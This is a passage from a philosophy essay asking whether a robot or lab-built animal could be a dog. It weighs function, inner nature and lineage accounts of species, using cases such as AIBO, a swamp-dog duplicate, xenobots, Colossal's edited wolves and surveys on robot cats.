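She might do better to argue that the samples can change. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which are chemically very different but have the same texture. Putnam thought that if H₂O and XYZ had both been common on Earth, we would have had two kinds of water. So if robots and spaniels had both been around when people were first learning the word "dog", it might have covered two kinds of thing, as "jade" does. It might still come to cover both, if enough generations of children learn it from both. But the word would then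 have acquired a wider meaning, and that would not show that AIBO was a dog in 2002, any more than deciding to call XYZ water would show that people drank it in 1750.

### Whether dogs have anything like an atomic number

So far the theory has relied on a nature that all the samples share. For gold, that nature is having atoms with 79 protons. Dogs would have the same sort of essence only if every dog had something inside it that nothing else has, and the obvious candidate is DNA.

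Biologists generally don't expect to find an inner feature that all dogs and only dogs share. DNA changes a little with each generation, through copying errors and because each parent passes on only half of its own. Any particular stretch could be missing or altered in a puppy born to two healthy spaniels, and the puppy would still be a dog. There is also no sharp line between dogs and wolves. They can breed together and have fertile offspring, and dogs came from wolves so gradually that there was presumably never a litter of dogs with a wolf for a mother.

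DNA isn't enough to make something a dog either. A skin sample has all the DNA of the dog it came from. Dogs can also catch a cancer made of living canine cells, which pass between dogs during mating and descend from a dog that died thousands of years ago. Neither the skin sample nor the tumour is a dog. The arrangement of the material matters too, just as carbon is graphite only when its atoms are arranged in a certain way.

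In an early reply to Kripke and Putnam, published in 1981, John Dupré objected that the kinds biologists recognise often don't match the ones ordinary words pick out. Botanists at the time put onions and garlic in the lily family, but in ordinary usage an onion isn't a lily. He also doubted that there is a single relation of being the same kind. Taxonomists disagree, for example, about whether dogs are a species of their own or a subspecies of the wolf. If "dog" applied to everything of the same species as the samples, the second classification would make every wolf a dog. So pointing at Rex and saying "that kind of thing" doesn't settle whether one means spaniels, dogs, wolves and dogs together, or mammals.

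Dupré concluded that there are many equally real ways of sorting living things, and that which we should use depends on our interests. Putnam later came close to agreeing. In a passage quoted by McDowell, Putnam thought an evolutionary biologist would probably say that descent from wolves is part of the essence of dogs, and a molecular biologist would probably say that it isn't.

### Two test cases

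Two imaginary dogs help show what these views imply. The silicon dog behaves like a spaniel in every way its owner could notice, but it has chips, motors and a battery inside. The cell-built dog is assembled in a laboratory from canine cells, and no vet could tell it from a spaniel.

If dogs had an essence like that of gold, the silicon dog would lack it and the cell-built dog would have it. On Dupré's more permissive view, how we should classify something depends on why we are classifying it. A landlord worried about barking has a reason to group the silicon dog with spaniels, but it is hard to think of a reason a biologist would have. A vet would group the cell-built dog with spaniels because it would get the same injections, but somebody drawing up a family tree might not.

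### Clusters of properties

The American philosopher Richard Boyd kept natural kinds but dropped the requirement that all members of a kind share one property. On his account, the members of a species have a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of common causes. Dogs bark, pant when they are hot, have 42 teeth as adults and read human gestures well. No single one of these properties is required, so a mute dog with hardly any teeth is still a dog. Dogs tend to share the properties because they inherit them from common ancestors, spread them by interbreeding and develop in similar ways. Boyd called such a group of properties a homeostatic property cluster, "homeostatic" because the causes tend to keep it stable.

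This account deals well with genetic variation, since a puppy can lack any given gene and still have most of the cluster. It also leads us to expect borderline cases, such as crosses between dogs and wolves. It is less clear how to draw the boundaries of a kind on this account. Dogs and wolves share most of the properties and most of the causes, so somebody has to decide which differences are large enough to matter. Dupré would say that this decision depends on our interests.

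The silicon dog has much of the cluster, including barking and following a pointing finger. Arguably, it has these properties because dogs do, since its designers copied them from dogs. But they occur together in the robot because its manufacturer chose to combine them. Next year's model could bark without panting, or follow gestures without having legs. In a dog, the properties depend on one another and on how the animal grew.

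The difference affects what we can infer. Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, argues that belief in natural kinds is justified by their role in inductive arguments, laws of nature and causal explanations, and she counts biological groups such as species as natural kinds. If a worming tablet is safe for beagles, that is some evidence that it is safe for spaniels, but it isn't evidence of anything about the silicon dog. What we learn about dogs would apply to the robot only for the features that somebody chose to copy. Once the cell-built dog was alive, the same processes would keep its properties together as in any other dog, and it could have puppies with a spaniel. The tablet's safety for beagles would also be some evidence that it was safe for this dog. On Boyd's account, the cell-built dog is at least a very good candidate for being a dog, although it lacks one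 of the usual causes, being born to dogs.

### Devitt's partly inner essences

Most philosophers of biology took facts like these to show that species have no inner essences. Michael Devitt disagreed, arguing in *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism* (2008) and in his book *Biological Essentialism* (2023) that the essence of a species consists at least partly of underlying inner properties, most of them genetic.

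His argument is about how we explain animals' traits. Indian rhinos have one horn and African rhinos have two. Evolution explains how this difference came about, but Devitt thinks that explaining what makes an Indian rhino grow one horn requires mentioning something inside the animal. We also explain traits by saying what kind of animal has them. If someone asks why a puppy pants when it is hot, "Because it's a dog, and dogs do" is an informative answer. Devitt thinks it is informative only if being a dog partly consists in having the inner properties that produce the panting. On his view, the inner part of the essence can allow for variation, so dogs need not all have exactly the same genes, and it can be vague where one species shades into another.

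Tim Lewens, in *Species, Essence and Explanation* (2012), denied that if belonging to a species explains an animal's traits, the species must have an inner essence. Being a tiger can explain why an animal has stripes, even if nothing about its insides is essential to being a tiger. It could be enough that the animals we group together as tigers, on whatever grounds, have genes that give them stripes. Similarly, "because she's a Smith" can explain why a girl has red hair, if red hair runs in the family. But being a Smith doesn't consist in having the gene for red hair, since her dark-haired brother is a Smith too. Marc Ereshefsky looked at several revived forms of essentialism, including Devitt's and Boyd's, and thought they had many drawbacks and no benefits.

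I think that Lewens's reply is a good one, which leaves Devitt with a weaker position than he wanted.

If an animal's insides explain its traits without being essential to its kind, the fact that dogs pant because of their genes doesn't show that something must have those genes to be a dog.

On Devitt's view, the silicon dog isn't a dog because it has none of the inner properties that make dogs grow and behave as they do. The cell-built dog has all of these properties, but they may not be enough to make it a dog, since Devitt holds that the essence of a species is partly historical. His verdict would depend on whether taking cells from dogs gives an animal the right sort of history.

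### A weaker claim about insides

Boyd, Devitt and Putnam disagree about what makes a dog a dog, but on each of their accounts the silicon dog isn't one, at least in the main sense of the word. They can agree on this because the silicon dog is excluded if a dog must be a living animal, with a body that grew, feeds itself and replaces its own parts. Nobody has to find an essence that all dogs share and nothing else has. Genetic variation among dogs is no objection to this requirement, because all the variation biologists have found is among living animals.

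A defender of the silicon dog could answer that a machine might one day also take in raw materials, repair itself and grow from something small. Perhaps it would then be alive, which would remove one obstacle to its being a dog. But its whole chemistry and development would still differ from a dog's, so it would be like Putnam's Martian tigers, which are alive but not clearly tigers.

Cases between the two test cases are harder, because a thing can share a dog's organisation without sharing its material. Suppose a surgeon replaces a spaniel's heart with a pump, then a leg with an artificial one, then its nerve cells one by one with tiny devices that pass on the same signals. The spaniel is certainly still a dog after the first operation. If the surgeon continues until no living cell is left, the result has much of a dog's organisation and none of its material. The diamond comparison doesn't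 settle this case, because a synthetic diamond has both the right atoms and the right arrangement. Someone who thinks organisation is what matters could accept the result as a dog, but it is far more like a dog than AIBO, whose designers copied only a dog's outline.

The cell-built dog raises a different doubt, about whether inner nature is enough. Its insides match an ordinary dog's down to the last cell, so it is a dog if inner nature is all that matters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a chemically perfect imitation of Château Latour, a famous Bordeaux, is still a fake because the real wine has to come from a particular vineyard, while any vodka is real vodka, no matter who made it. Whether the cell-built dog is a dog depends on whether origin matters for dogs, as it does for Château Latour, or doesn't, as with vodka, and we couldn't learn that by examining its insides.

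## Does origin make something a dog?

Many biologists would decide whether the cell-built dog is a dog by asking about its ancestors rather than looking inside it. They sort living things into lineages, lines of ancestors and descendants linked by reproduction. On this approach, a spaniel is a dog because it descends from dogs. Devitt (2021), in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, quotes two philosophers of biology who found "close to a consensus in thinking that species are identified by their histories".

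### Species as lineages

*A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), by the biologist Michael Ghiselin, took the idea further by proposing that a species is an individual, meaning a particular thing with a proper name, not an organism. Philosophers had usually treated a species as a class, like triangles, which includes anything with the right properties. Ghiselin compared species to firms. Sony's employees are parts of the firm rather than examples of it, and resembling them isn't enough to make someone an employee. Similarly, Ghiselin held that a dog is part of its species and that the species has no defining properties.

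The philosopher David Hull developed this view in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). He argued that species can play their role in evolutionary theory only if they are historical entities, located in space and time. A species begins somewhere, spreads, changes and dies out, unlike the class of triangles.

Okasha (2002), in *Darwinian Metaphysics*, thinks it is largely a matter of convention whether we call a species an individual or a kind. Either way, we can ask what makes Rover belong to *Canis familiaris*, the biologists' name for dogs, and not to some other species. The lineage view gives the same answer in both vocabularies:

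x is a dog if and only if x belongs to the lineage of dogs.

Suppose an animal that matches a tiger molecule for molecule evolved on another planet. Unlike Putnam's Martian tigers, which had a different chemistry from ours, it would differ from our tigers only in its ancestry. On the lineage view it isn't a tiger, because it has no ancestors in common with tigers. Lange (1995) likewise infers that creatures from another planet would not be robins, since they would have a separate evolutionary origin.

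Engineers can improve a robot dog's gait, fur and insides, but no improvement can give it dog ancestors. So if "dog" is the name of a lineage, no robot built from scratch could be a dog.

"Origin" here means more than a starting point. Ereshefsky (2019), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, argues that a species is identified by the path it has taken, not by where it began. When a river cuts a few animals off from the rest, whether they have founded a new species depends partly on what happens afterwards, since the river may dry up and the two groups may merge again. What matters for a single animal is its place on such a path, which it normally gets by having parents who are already on it.

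### Why descent rather than resemblance

The genetic variation that counts against an inner essence is compatible with the lineage view. Okasha adds that even a gene found in every living dog and in nothing else wouldn't be what made them dogs, because biologists would very probably put a mutant puppy without it in the same species as its parents.

Resemblance also gives the wrong groups. Some mosquitoes look so alike that naturalists long took them for one species, but they don't breed with each other, and biologists now count them as several. A Great Dane and a Chihuahua look far less alike, yet both are dogs. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness, and within a few decades some of them had floppy ears, wagged their tails and sought out human company, but they were still foxes. The lineage view and the view that a dog needs a dog's insides both explain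 this easily, so the example doesn't favor either one.

A better reason to prefer descent is that dogs change over time. The first dogs looked much like wolves, and dogs in ten thousand years may look unrecognisable to us. Descent would still connect them all, just as a firm can remain the same firm after replacing all its staff and products.

Okasha thinks Kripke and Putnam were right that an animal's looks are only a sign of something deeper that determines its species, but wrong that this deeper thing is inside the animal. He quotes Darwin's remark that "community of descent is the hidden bond" naturalists had been seeking without knowing it. However, lineage differs from gold's atomic number in what it explains. Having 79 protons makes something gold and also explains why it is yellow, whereas belonging to a lineage may make Rover a dog, but to explain why he pants we have to mention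 his genes and how he grew.

In *Historical Biological Essentialism*, Devitt (2018) holds that the essence of a species is only partly inner, because he thinks biology needs historical explanations as well as ones that appeal to inner nature. He also thinks the lineage view needs more detail. A complete account has to distinguish zebras from horses, and a species from its own descendants. "Descended from certain wolves" doesn't pick out dogs, since many wolves descend from those same wolves, so the account has to include something besides ancestry that separated the dogs' branch from the rest.

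### Interbreeding, similarity and ways of life

*Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* cites a 1997 count that found biologists had offered at least 28 definitions of a species. Okasha sorts them into four families, one of which is the lineage view.

The best known of the others comes from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who defined species as groups of populations that breed with each other and not with outsiders. Genes mix within such a group but seldom cross between groups, which explains why animals come in fairly distinct sorts. But the definition doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce without sex, and two populations that can each interbreed with a third can't always interbreed with each other. For example, some Californian salamanders live in a ring of populations around a valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed all the way round, but where the two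 ends of the ring meet, the salamanders mostly don't. The definition is also awkward for dogs, because they can have fertile offspring with wolves.

Another family of accounts puts organisms in the same species if they are similar enough overall across many observable traits. This approach seems the most promising for the silicon dog, which would score well if behaviour counted for a lot and badly if anatomy did. But there is no principled way to choose the weights, and different weights give different species. Okasha reports that this is why few biologists favour the approach.

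Ecological definitions put two organisms in the same species if they live off the same resources in the same habitats. The silicon dog lives in a house, as a pet dog does, but it runs on mains electricity instead of food. These definitions also leave unclear how finely to divide ways of life, since a sheepdog and a lapdog live quite differently.

These definitions are less opposed to the lineage view than they look. As *Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* explains, the biologist Kevin de Queiroz noticed that the interbreeding, ecological and genealogical definitions all treat a species as a separately evolving lineage, but disagree about what keeps it separate. If he is right, even definitions that seem to be about breeding or habitat exclude the tiger from another planet.

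Devitt replies that such definitions explain what makes a group of animals a species, rather than a subspecies or a genus, but not what makes Rover a dog. These are different questions, but if a species has to be a single lineage, it is hard to see how an animal with no connection to that lineage could be a member.

In *What Species Are Individuals?*, Dupré thinks sexual reproduction is the most plausible thing to hold a lineage together as an individual, and most species don't reproduce sexually. This is a serious problem for a general theory of species as individuals, but it doesn't affect dogs, which do reproduce sexually.

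The ordinary word "dog" may not mean what biologists mean by *Canis familiaris*. Ordinary words sometimes group animals by descent. Most people stopped calling whales fish once they learned that whales are mammals. But we still call both salmon and lungfish "fish", although a lungfish is more closely related to us than to a salmon. The lineage view excludes every robot from *Canis familiaris*. To conclude that no robot is a dog, we also have to assume that "dog" groups animals by descent, more like "mammal" than "fish".

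### The swamp dog

In 1987, the American philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that separates a thing's history from everything else about it. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Davidson argued that it couldn't recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and that its words would mean nothing, because it had never learned them.

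Suppose that while Rex, a spaniel, is asleep at home, lightning strikes a tree in a swamp and a perfect copy of him walks out. The swamp dog has Rex's inner nature but not his origin. Its origin is even less connected with dogs than AIBO's, since AIBO's designers at least had dogs in mind.

The swamp dog can fetch and bark as well as Rex can. But on Millikan's account, nothing in it has a proper function, not even its heart, just as the AIBO assembled by accident in a scrapyard had none. So someone who says the swamp dog lacks only the right origin must mean by "function" what a thing can do now.

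The lineage view implies that the swamp dog is not a dog, which is hard to accept when we imagine a vet giving it its injections. A defender can answer that the vet's knowledge applies because the swamp dog's body works like a dog's. That is all that matters for injections, and ancestry is a separate question. This reply seems fair. We also have reason not to trust our reactions very far, because in the real world everything with a dog's insides also has dogs for ancestors, so nobody using the word "dog" has ever had to decide which of the two makes something a dog. Perhaps our use of the word doesn't settle the matter, as McDowell thought usage might not for XYZ.

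Suppose the swamp dog has puppies with a spaniel. It would be very odd to deny that the puppies are dogs, since their mother is a dog and nothing distinguishes them from her other litters. Hull himself allowed that an organism with a separate origin, even an artificial one, might become part of a species by breeding with its members. On his view, the swamp dog could join the dogs much as an immigrant can become a citizen without having citizens for parents. A neutered spaniel doesn't need to breed because it is a dog by birth. The silicon dog was not born to dogs and cannot breed with them, so it doesn't qualify either way.

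A weaker version of the swamp dog case has occurred in nature. Nautilus' *What an Extinct Bird Re-Evolving Says About Species* (2019) describes the flightless rails of Aldabra, an island near Madagascar. The sea covered the island around 136,000 years ago and wiped them out. Flying rails later settled there again, and their descendants also became flightless. The bones of the old and new birds are almost impossible to tell apart, and some reports said that the same species had evolved twice. On the lineage view that can't be quite right, because the modern birds don't descend from the extinct ones. But unlike the swamp dog and ordinary dogs, both descend from the same stock of flying rails, so they may be two branches of one species.

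### How much human making an origin can bear

People have bred dogs for thousands of years. Bianchini (2021), in *A New Definition of “Artificial” for Two Artificial Sciences*, recalls Aristotle's distinction between arts that imitate nature and arts that, like medicine, complete what nature has left unfinished. Dog breeding is the second kind, because a breeder chooses which dogs mate but relies on them to reproduce. However strange the resulting animal looks, it has dogs for parents. A robot dog is the first kind, because it imitates a dog but isn't produced by dogs reproducing.

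Cloning replaces more of ordinary reproduction. In 2005 researchers in Seoul announced the first cloned dog, an Afghan hound they named Snuppy. They replaced the nucleus of one dog's egg with the nucleus of a cell from another adult dog's ear, and a third dog carried the embryo. Snuppy had no father in the usual sense, but his DNA and the egg came from dogs and a dog gave birth to him, so he counts as a dog on all but an oddly strict view of lineage.

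All the cells of the cell-built dog descend from the cells of dogs, but no dog conceived or carried it. Whether it belongs to the lineage depends on whether assembling an animal from cells is close enough to reproduction. There are many cases between it and Snuppy, such as a clone grown in an artificial womb, and there is no obvious place to draw a line. If any of these animals can have puppies with an ordinary dog, Hull's version gives it another way to belong to the lineage.

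Xenobots show that a thing can be made of cells from a species without belonging to that species. In *Consider the Xenobot*, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj describe how researchers make these tiny machines. A computer program tries out many body designs and keeps improving those that do best at some task. The researchers then build the most successful designs from stem cells taken from African clawed frog embryos. The results can move through water and heal when damaged, and a later version could make copies of itself. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj note that the word "robot" suits xenobots rather well, because the robots in Karel Čapek's play, which popularized the word, were organic, not metal.

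Every cell in a xenobot descends from frogs, but a xenobot isn't a frog. The lineage view might explain part of this by saying that xenobots come from a laboratory and not from frog reproduction. But an embryo that splits in two can grow into two complete frogs, while cells that researchers separate from an embryo can become a xenobot. The cells came from a frog embryo in both cases, and the clearest difference is what they turned into. Similarly, the contagious cancer that descends from a dog isn't a dog. So the right ancestry isn't enough, and something about how the resulting body is organised matters too, which is roughly what Devitt wanted.

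A xenobot made from dog cells would be a living machine with no legs or nose, and it would be no more a dog than a sample of dog skin is.

### The wolves that Colossal called dire wolves

In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large wolf-like animal that died out in the Americas more than 10,000 years ago. The company had recovered dire wolf DNA from a tooth and a skull. Its scientists then made 20 edits in 14 genes of grey wolf cells, cloned the edited cells and had domestic dogs carry the embryos. Three pups survived. Fifteen of the edits copied gene variants found in dire wolves. The company used other variants for the pale coat because the dire wolf's own might have made a grey wolf deaf or blind.

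Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, defended the name by telling *New Scientist* that the company was using a definition of species based on form, under which animals that look like dire wolves are dire wolves. In other interviews she also cited behaviour and the role an animal fills. Colossal calls its approach "functional de-extinction".

The canid specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, replied later that month that the three animals were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. Under the IUCN's guidelines, a proxy is a substitute for an extinct species, made to restore the ecological role that the species used to play.

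Colossal's wolves do badly as dire wolves on all three criteria. By origin, they descend from grey wolves. Their inner nature is also mostly that of a grey wolf. Shapiro put the similarity between the grey wolf and dire wolf genomes at about 99.5%, which still leaves millions of differences in a genome of some 2.4 billion letters, and the company edited 20 places. They don't function as dire wolves did, because they live in a fenced preserve where people feed them. They may look like dire wolves, but there is no living dire wolf to compare them with.

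In May 2025 Shapiro told *New Scientist* that the animals were "grey wolves with 20 edits" and that the company had said so from the start. Colossal then insisted that it had still brought back the dire wolf, and said that species are a human construct and other scientists were free to use another name. By then the two sides agreed about what the company had done to the cells but disagreed about what makes an animal a dire wolf. In its last reply, Colossal came close to saying that nothing in particular does, which, if true, would make its announcement much less impressive.

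The case would be harder if Colossal made every edit, so that the animal's genome matched a dire wolf's exactly. Brigandt notes in *Biological species* that attempts at de-extinction have led philosophers to reconsider what it takes for a species to persist. On a strict lineage view, the complete copy would not be a dire wolf, because the line of parents and offspring ended thousands of years ago. But unlike the swamp dog's resemblance to dogs, its resemblance to dire wolves would not be a coincidence, since scientists would have copied its genome from the remains of real ones. Someone could count this as an unusual kind of descent, but they would have to explain why copying DNA counts when copying behaviour doesn't, because the silicon dog's designers copied from dogs too. One possible answer is that DNA is what parents pass on to their offspring.

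### Eight cases

The table applies the three criteria to eight cases. "Function" means doing now what pet or working dogs do for people. "Inner nature" means having a living body organised like a dog's. "Origin" means coming from dogs by reproduction or something close to it. Colossal's wolves were meant to be dire wolves, not dogs, so the table instead uses a grey wolf genetically edited to look and behave like a dog.

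| Case | Function | Inner nature | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puppy | Not much yet | Yes | Yes |
| A clone of a dog | Yes | Yes | Yes, by an unusual route |
| A chance duplicate (the swamp dog) | Yes, if history doesn't matter to function | Yes | No |
| A grey wolf edited to pass for a dog | Yes | Very nearly | No, though it shares ancestors with dogs |
| A dog whose parts a surgeon replaces one by one | Yes | Yes at first; at the end, only the organisation | Yes, for the dog that entered surgery |
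| A machine made of canine cells | No | The right cells, wrongly organised | Only for the cells |
| A silicon robot that behaves just like a dog | Yes | No | No |
| A guide robot that looks nothing like a dog | One job only | No | No |

The puppy and the clone are dogs on any sensible view, even though the puppy isn't useful to anyone yet. That is another reason to doubt that function makes something a dog. The silicon robot, by contrast, has only the function. Anyone who calls it a dog has to rely entirely on function, and would then have trouble explaining why the guide robot isn't at least partly a dog, since guiding doesn't depend on looks.

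The swamp dog separates inner nature from origin most clearly, because it has a dog's inner nature but not a dog's origin. The edited wolf separates them less clearly. Dogs and wolves are so similar in both respects that whether it is a dog may depend on whether we treat dogs as a species or as a kind of wolf. The machine made of canine cells has some of a dog's inner nature and some of its origin, but not enough of either to count as a dog.

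The dog with replaced parts, whom we can again call Rex, is difficult for a different reason. After the last operation, we might ask both whether he is still Rex and whether he is still a dog. Okasha draws the corresponding distinction about essences, between what makes something a dog and what a particular dog could not exist without. The clone shows that the two questions can have different answers. A clone of Rex is certainly a dog, but it isn't Rex, since both could be alive at the same time.

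Wiggins would say that Rex could not survive ceasing to be a dog, because he holds that an animal belongs to its species essentially. Devitt (2018), in *Individual Essentialism in Biology*, calls this doctrine "Essential membership". Okasha rejects it, following the philosopher Joseph LaPorte. If a river cuts off a small group of animals and the group becomes a new species, any of those animals might have been on the other bank when the river moved. The same animal would then have belonged to the old species, so it does not belong to its actual species essentially.

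This argument shows that an animal might have belonged to a different species, but not that it could leave its species during its life. It does, however, remove the main reason for thinking that Rex couldn't survive ceasing to be a dog. If Rex survives as long as each change is gradual and his memories and habits continue throughout, the thing on the operating table may well be Rex.

Whether the finished Rex is a dog depends on the criteria in the table. No operation can change the fact that he was born to dogs, but that isn't enough to make him a dog now, even on the lineage view. His ashes would also have come from an animal born to dogs, and they aren't a dog. It seems that an animal born into the lineage must also stay alive to remain a dog in the full sense. If the finished Rex has no living cells, then whether he is still a dog depends on whether a body of tiny devices can be alive.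 His owner can be right that he is still Rex without knowing whether he is still a dog.

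## What people judge: robot cats, changed purposes and AIBO

Philosophers have mostly tested the three criteria against their own intuitions. Putnam was sure that if all cats had been robots from the start, they would still be cats, whereas Katz was sure that there would then be no cats. Psychologists and philosophers have since asked students, online volunteers and schoolchildren about such cases. Other researchers have watched children play with an AIBO.

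### What a survey can settle

Whether natural kinds have essences is a question about the world, so evidence about what people believe can't answer it. Whales were mammals even when most people called them fish. Braisby and colleagues accept this limit on their own experiments. But Kripke and Putnam argued from claims about what we would all say, and experiments can test those claims.

Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, think that speakers' reactions matter more than this. They discuss another of Putnam's stories, in which we discover that pencils are organisms, with nerves and spawn. Putnam thought that "pencil" would then turn out to name a kind of organism, because we use the word for whatever has the same nature as the pencils around us. Cohnitz and Haukioja wonder whether we do use it that way. We might use it for anything that writes with a thin core in a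 protective casing, regardless of what else is inside.

Cohnitz and Haukioja argue that which of these is right depends on how we are disposed to use the word and to correct ourselves when we learn more. Suppose everyone in some town treated "dog" as the name of a job and gave it to any machine that did the job. Insisting that the word really referred to an animal species wouldn't help to explain how the townspeople manage to buy dogs, walk them and warn each other about them. The American philosopher David Lewis, by contrast, thought that some properties mark real divisions in nature, and that our words tend to refer to those whatever we intend. But if Cohnitz and Haukioja are right, we can find out by experiment whether "dog" is a word for a function.

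People's first answers are not always a good guide to what they mean by a word. Jylkkä (2008), in *Concepts and Reference*, points out that he might mistake a cleverly built robot for a cat. His answer once he knew all the relevant facts would be much better evidence of what he means by "cat". This is why, in most of the experiments, people learn what is inside the animal before they say what it is.

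### A pet that turns out to be a robot

The American psychologist Frank Keil described some of the best-known studies in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989). In one, children heard that doctors had dyed a raccoon black with a white stripe and sewn a sac of smelly liquid into it. In the picture, it now looked just like a skunk. Most of the youngest children, who were about five, said it was a skunk, while most of those aged nine or ten said it was still a raccoon. But when the story was about a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder, children of all ages said it was now a bird feeder. Even the five-year-olds, though, wouldn't accept that doctors could turn a porcupine into a cactus.

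Keil also used stories about discoveries. In one, an animal that looks and behaves like a horse turns out to have a cow's insides, and cows as parents and offspring. Braisby, Franks and Hampton report in *On the Psychological Basis for Rigid Designation* that the adults Keil tested thought such a discovery could change how we should classify an animal, but not an artefact. This fits what Putnam says about cats and what Thomasson says about chairs.

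Braisby and colleagues then tried Putnam's robots on students at two London universities, 28 in a first experiment and 37 in a second. The students read three stories about a pet cat called Tibby:

- The vet examines Tibby and finds that she is a robot controlled from Mars, although cats are known to be mammals.
- Scientists discover that all cats are robots controlled from Mars, and Tibby is one too.
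- Scientists discover that no cat can miaow, and that parasites in cats' fur make the noise.

They also read matching stories about tigers, lemons, oaks, water, gold and bronze. After each story they marked six statements as true or false.

The vet story is the closest to the case of a robot dog, because Tibby is a single machine in a world of flesh-and-blood cats. Putnam's theory implies that she isn't a cat, but the students marked "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" and its counterparts for the other kinds as true about half the time. When the discovery was about all members of a kind, they marked such statements true 87% of the time in the first experiment and 90% in the second. These figures pool the seven kinds, which did not differ reliably in the second experiment.

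This result doesn't establish that half of us think a robot can be a cat. Some students may have answered "true" because the second of the statement's two claims, that we were wrong about Tibby being a mammal, is plainly true in the story. Her owner has also called her a cat for as long as he has had her, and may not want to stop because of something the vet said. AIBO owners, by contrast, don't have to give up a belief that their robot was a mammal.

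The students were also inconsistent. In the story about the vet, they gave the same verdict on the statement that Tibby is a cat and on "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars" 34% of the time in the first experiment and 20% in the second. When Braisby and colleagues asked the second group whether somebody could do this and still be consistent, 27 of the 37 said no. Braisby and colleagues had drawn two readings from Canfield's tigers, and they think the students were switching between them.

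The story in which all cats are robots also bears on the dispute between Katz and Putnam. The students accepted "Cats do not exist" and its counterparts in only about 10% of cases, as Putnam would have expected. But they accepted "There are no such things as cats, only robots controlled from Mars" and its counterparts in 31% of cases in the first experiment and 19% in the second, although this wording differed only in mentioning the robots and the discovery was the same. Most answers fit Putnam's view with either wording, but the majority was smaller when the statement mentioned robots.

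### One sense or two

If "cat" has two senses, we might expect people to say so when given the chance. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, a 2009 study by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja, let people answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" as well as "yes" or "no". Only 17% gave the mixed answer. The study used invented kinds because it is hard to tell people a story about robot cats without pushing them towards one answer. Jylkkä, whose thesis includes the study, takes its two experiments to support Putnam's view that, for ordinary speakers, a hidden nature determines what belongs to a natural kind.

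Haukioja took part in three later experiments, published in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), whose results were less favourable to Putnam. Speakers gave weight to both appearance and underlying nature. The more a new sample resembled the familiar ones, the more willing they were to call it by the same name. If people treat "dog" the same way, they should be more willing to apply it to the silicon dog than to AIBO, and most willing to apply it to the cell-built dog.

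Something can seem to be partly a dog in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can be a borderline case, as a man who is five foot eleven is a borderline case of being tall because he is near the middle of a single scale. Or it can meet one standard for being a dog but not another. Many people say that a painter who works only for money and doesn't care about art is an artist in one sense but ultimately not a true artist, because they apply two standards and he meets only one. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, suspected that we also have two standards for natural kinds, one for how things look and behave and one for what is inside them.

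They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who showed they had understood the story. Some read about something from Twin Earth that looked just like our gold, tigers or water but was different inside. The others read about something that was different both inside and in appearance. Everyone could give one of three answers: it was gold (or a tiger, or water), it was not, or it was in one sense but, in another sense, was not truly that kind of thing at all, if you think about what it really means to be one. The table gives the answers of those who read about a lookalike.

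| | In one sense yes, in another no | Simply yes | Simply no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

When the thing didn't even look right, most people simply said no, from 69% for gold to 81% for water, so appearance does count for something. Tigers are the closest of the three to dogs, and for them the mixed answer was only slightly more common than a plain no. Together, the two answers show that 79% of people thought there was at least one sense in which the Twin Earth animals were not tigers.

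Tobia and colleagues doubt that people who gave the mixed answer were only calling the animal a tiger loosely, as we can call a plastic lemon a lemon. They point out that people say something similar about a woman who looks after her children only to be seen to care. People say she is a mother in one sense but not in another, even though she is literally a mother. The comparison isn't very convincing, because people who say that she isn't really a mother are criticising her for falling short of what mothers should be. Saying that the animal from Twin Earth isn't really a tiger doesn't criticise it.

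A second group of 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read about a lookalike gave an average of 4.7 to the claim that there was a sense in which it belonged to the kind, and 4.4 to the claim that there was a sense in which it did not. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4, and Tobia and colleagues admit that stronger agreement would have been better evidence for two senses.

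They had more success in showing that the setting makes a difference. They told 456 people about a controversy over whether the thing from Twin Earth belonged to the kind. For some, the controversy arose from a university rule about what science students must have for their practical tests. For others, it arose from a town rule about what residents need approval to do, such as adopting tigers as pets. People were more willing to say that the thing belonged to the kind in the town case. Tobia and colleagues found the same difference with a story about laboratory fish that were just like salmon except in their genes, both among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

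This suggests that the town might have trouble applying its limit of two dogs per household to the silicon dog, although it had none with AIBO. If the limit exists because of barking, many residents would probably want to count a machine that barked all night. But they might be judging what the rule ought to cover rather than what the word "dog" means. A council could avoid the question by extending the rule to robots that bark.

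### When an animal loses its purpose

None of these experiments changed what an animal was for. David Rose and Shaun Nichols tested that change in *Teleological Essentialism* (2019). They suspected that when people think an animal has a hidden essence, they take that essence to be a purpose rather than something like DNA. One of their examples was the bee, whose purpose people take to be making honey. Psychologists had shown that we care about insides by using stories in which an animal's surface or insides change. Rose and Nichols used the same kinds of story but varied whether the animal kept its purpose. People tended to judge what kind of animal it was by its purpose.

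If Rose and Nichols are right, the functional argument has more popular support than the guard llama example suggested. Someone who thinks dogs are for keeping people company might count a robot as a dog because it does that.

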